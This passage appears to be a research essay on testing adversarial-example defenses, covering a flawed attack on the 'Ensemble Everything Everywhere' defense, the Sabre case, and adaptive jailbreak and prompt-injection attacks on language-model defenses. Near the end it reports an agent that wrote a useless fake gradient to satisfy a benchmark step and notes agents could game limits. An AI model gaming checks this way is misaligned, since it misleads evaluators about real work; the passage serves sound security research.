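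The defense is a difficult case for the hypothesis. Large changes that follow its gradients produce recognizable pictures, yet small changes still fool it on most images. The change resembles the new class in some of the successful attacks that Zhang and colleagues print. The rest are ordinary adversarial examples, and the model's errors on them can't be justified by appealing to human perception.

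Fort could answer that attacks people recognize should not count as failures. That would protect the hypothesis but make it nearly empty, because a model that only recognizable attacks can fool would be robust by definition, and no measurement could show otherwise. To test the hypothesis, researchers would need to measure human agreement separately, on a random sample of successful attacks, and then see whether models with more recognizable attacks are fooled less often by unrecognizable ones.

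The original paper contains a further reason for caution. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that they could make attacks look meaningful by building each one as a sum of changes at several resolutions, even against ordinary pretrained classifiers and CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. They used this method to turn those models into image generators. Such classifiers are not robust, so the recognizable pictures must have come at least partly from the way the attacks were built.

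The defense takes in each picture at four resolutions, so even a plain gradient attack on it combines coarse and fine changes. This could explain why the results look like objects even if the model is easy to fool. Fort and Lakshminarayanan wrote only that their pictures suggested noise-like attacks were at least much harder to find. Such attacks would also be harder to find if the defense were masking its gradients.

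## What does the exchange show about how defenses should be tested?

The exchange supports the established rule that researchers should test a defense with attacks designed for it. The error in Zhang and colleagues' first report suggests that attackers should also show that they kept to the permitted limit. They can do this easily by saving the attacked images and measuring them separately.

### Where the rules came from

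Two of the evaluators had helped set the standards they applied. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that gave an attacker little or no useful guidance. Their attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The two defenses that held up both used adversarial training.

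Athalye and colleagues described three things that can make a defense's gradients unreliable: operations whose gradient is missing or misleading, randomness, and computations so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes. "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" has the first problem because of CrossMax and the second because of its noise and shifts.

The 2018 paper also lists warning signs of a faulty evaluation. These include a one-step attack beating one that takes many steps, random guessing finding adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, and an attack sometimes failing even with no limit on its changes.

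Athalye and colleagues kept each attack within the limit set in the defense's paper. They pointed out that adversarial examples are often easy to find outside that limit, but only attacks within it can show that the original claims were wrong. Zhang and colleagues accidentally broke this rule.

By 2020, nearly all new defenses were tested with some adaptive attack, compared with almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen of these defenses from three leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. Defense authors had often reused an attack built for an earlier defense without adapting it to their own.

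Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to attack the thirteen defenses. They advised attackers to find the one or two components that a complicated defense depends on and attack them as simply as possible. One of the defenses, k-Winners-Take-All, kept only the largest activations in each layer, so a small change to the picture could change which ones it kept. CrossMax's ranking step causes a similar problem, and Zhang and colleagues followed the same advice by replacing it with a mean.

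The 2020 paper is also relevant to the versions of Fort's defense that use light adversarial training, which outside researchers haven't tested. Tramèr and colleagues found that combining adversarial training with many of the defenses they studied gave less robustness than adversarial training alone. If the attack used in training is too weak to find adversarial examples, training on its results does little to make the model robust.

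### Why a standard suite is not enough

AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every model, so it can't replace CrossMax with a mean or otherwise adapt to a particular design. It can also fail on randomized models. When it detects one, it prints a warning and suggests the gradient-only version that Fort and Lakshminarayanan used. Boytsov and colleagues say the warning is easy to miss and report that they had run AutoAttack on a randomized defense without knowing about the problem.

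The ensembles they built from ordinary classifiers scored, by their estimate, close to the best known results under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but had almost zero accuracy under an adaptive attack. The ensembles built from adversarially trained classifiers kept some real robustness.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan therefore followed the software's advice, but they mistakenly treated the result as strong evidence of robustness. Although a low score under AutoAttack shows that a defense is weak, a high score for a randomized defense is little evidence of robustness until someone has tried an attack designed for that defense.

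Developers can also introduce randomness by accident. Boytsov and colleagues give the example of a network left in training mode, in which some units switch off at random on each run. Because the model seems to have no random parts, a developer might then use the wrong version of AutoAttack.

### Checking the attack

The warning signs from 2018 help detect attacks that are too weak. An attack that exceeds the permitted limit would trigger none of them, because it succeeds more often than it should.

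Zhang and colleagues rechecked their results for the first report by running the images that had fooled the defense through it again with new random draws. This confirmed that the defense misclassified the images, but not that the images were close enough to the originals.

For a more complete check, the corrected report recommends that the attack code save its images and that a separate script then compare them with the original data and run them through the original defense. The separation matters because a check inside the faulty loop would also have measured from the wrong image, so every round would have passed.

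Saved images also make an attack much easier to verify than a defense. Athalye and colleagues note that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender must show that no method does. If an image is within the limit and the model misclassifies it, the attack has succeeded on that image, no matter how complicated the code that produced it. With a randomized defense, the script has to run each image several times. A hundred CIFAR images take up about 300 kilobytes uncompressed, so researchers could easily publish them with the paper.

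Another safeguard would be to run the attack on a network whose robustness is already well established. The faulty code allowed changes of up to 160/255, enough to reduce the accuracy of even the leading adversarially trained network to almost zero. That result would have given the group good reason to suspect a bug.

Neither safeguard shows whether an attack is strong enough.

### Code, contact and corrections

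Tramèr and colleagues contacted the teams behind all thirteen defenses before submitting their 2020 paper, and offered them code or adversarial images so they could check the attacks. One team didn't reply, and the others agreed that the attacks worked. The 2018 and 2020 papers also came with public code for every attack.

When Fort found the error in 2024, the group's attack code was in a private repository. His account begins with his attempt to reproduce the published attack and mentions no earlier offer of code or images. Such an offer would probably have prevented the mistake from being published, because Fort was already tracking the size of the changes in his own tests.

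The same standard applies to Fort, whose result for the 54-layer version outsiders can't check without the model and his attack code.

A correction may not reach everyone who saw the original result. The corrected report is a new version of the same paper, so people who look it up now will normally see the new figures first. But people who saved the first version, or saw its 0.3% quoted elsewhere, receive no notice. The change of title may lead some to think there are two separate evaluations. Tramèr's public apology reached only those who saw the thread. A short notice added to the paper that December could have warned other readers while the group repaired the attack.

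### The Sabre case

Six months before the first report, Carlini had criticized another group for errors in its code. The group's defense, Sabre, filters a picture before classifying it, and the group had presented it as about three times as robust as the best existing method. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, broke Sabre three times, changing one line of code each time. The group changed the defense after each of the first two breaks.

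| Version | Problem with the gradient | Carlini's change | CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | An unnecessary approximation replaced a usable gradient | Removed the approximation | 0% |
| First revision | A faulty rounding step made the gradient point the wrong way | Added an approximation for that step | 0% |
| Second revision | Plain rounding made the gradient zero | Left rounding out during the attack and restored it for the test | 0% |

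Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, writes that he emailed Sabre's authors six times in six weeks for details of the second revision, then asked the conference's program chairs for help. He published without the details, and broke the new version on the day its code appeared. He added dated updates to his post, and his paper includes the authors' response to his criticisms of their evaluation word for word.

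That response misunderstood the term "adaptive attack." It took the term to mean choosing the most effective of several existing attacks for each image, and it treated attacks designed against Sabre itself as outside the paper's scope. Carlini pointed out that AutoAttack's creators regard it as a complement to adaptive attacks.

Readers could have noticed the mistake in the Sabre paper more easily than the one in Zhang and colleagues' work. The Sabre paper reported more than 60% accuracy on handwritten digits when an attacker could change each pixel by half its range. Such an attacker can turn every picture into the same grey square, so no classifier can get more than 10% right on ten equally common digits. Zhang and colleagues' code allowed changes at least as large, but their published result was an accuracy near zero, which is possible for a weak defense. Readers would have had to measure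 the attacked images to see that anything was wrong.

Repairing an attack also differs from repairing a defense. Zhang and colleagues could replace the faulty steps freely, because any attack within the limit counts against the defense. When defenders add a component, they create a new defense, and the tests in their original paper no longer apply to it. Fort hasn't done this, since the 54-layer version is part of the original proposal. His case does resemble Sabre's in that Zhang and colleagues had to train their own model from the public code, as Carlini did for the second break of Sabre because the authors had not supplied one.

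### Does a record of failure make zero too easy to believe?

Zhang and colleagues wrote in their first report that, apart from adversarial training, all defenses supported only by experiments had eventually been broken. They concluded that new defenses need strong evidence. Carlini alone says he has broken more than 30 published defenses. Given this record, it was reasonable to doubt a claim of 72% robust accuracy based on 128 images.

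The same record may have made a near-zero result too easy to believe. Of the seven defenses that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018, four fell to 0% and two more to below 10%, so results of 3.5% and 0.3% would have looked normal to anyone who knew that history. This is an inference from the published figures, and there is no direct evidence of what the group expected.

In the first report, the last step of the attack repeated the previous one a few times, and accuracy fell from 19.8% to 3.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 12.5% to 0.3% on CIFAR-100. That step succeeded on about 82% and 98% of the images that had survived the earlier steps. This can happen with a randomized defense because each new attempt gets new random draws, and the group gave that as the reason for the restarts. But such a large, sudden improvement deserved scrutiny because it can also mean a bug, and a researcher who expects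 a defense to fail has less reason to look for one.

Past failures are good evidence that a new defense will fail, but weaker evidence of how badly. For example, the seventh defense in the 2018 study kept 55% accuracy. Here, the expectation of failure was correct, but the figures were wrong by about 8 and 13 points. It is fair to ask more work of defenders, because they have to rule out attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but attackers' results should be checked just as carefully, especially when the check takes one short script.

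### Language models and AI agents

Researchers have since applied the same standards to defenses for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defenses against jailbreaks, which get a model to produce forbidden content, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material that the model processes. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original evaluations had found success rates near zero.

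Nasr and colleagues argue that the field had gone backwards because many researchers were testing language models on fixed lists of known attacks. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a 2026 benchmark of 21 scenarios, attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time on the first attempt and 8–19% of the time when the attacker could respond to the model's answers over 15 rounds.

Checking an attack is harder with language models because text has no simple equivalent of the 8/255 limit. Someone has to judge whether the model did what the attacker wanted. Nasr and colleagues found that automated judges can be fooled, so they checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none merely exploited the scoring. They also advise researchers who propose defenses to try breaking them by hand and to make them easy for others to attack.

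In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since each defense needs its own. AI agents may change this by writing a new attack for each defense. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents can do this on 51 implementations of published image defenses and 24 simpler ones written as exercises. An agent receives the defense's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much each image may be changed, and must return altered versions of the images. A defense counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

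The best agent in the March 2025 preprint broke 11 of the 51 published defenses, or about 21%. In the conference version that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% and all the agents together broke 37%. The agents together broke 87% of the exercises.

"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" was among the defenses that no agent broke in the preprint. The best attempt lowered its accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.7%. Zhang and colleagues had met the benchmark's criterion for breaking it as soon as they transferred images from the averaged copy, before any of the steps affected by the error. The agents did break two of the three versions of Sabre in the benchmark.

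These scores are from 2025, and agents have improved quickly since. In *Claudini* (2026), agents that could build on more than 30 existing attacks on language models designed new attacks that outperformed all of them.

Automation makes separate checks more important, because an agent can satisfy a test without doing what the test is meant to measure. Carlini and colleagues found an example in the preprint, where the agents had to make each defense differentiable before attacking it. One agent wrote a made-up gradient that returned the sum of the pixel values, which was technically a gradient but useless for finding adversarial examples. An agent rewarded for low accuracy could also benefit from a loop that exceeds the limit, and it might produce far more attacks than people could inspect by hand.
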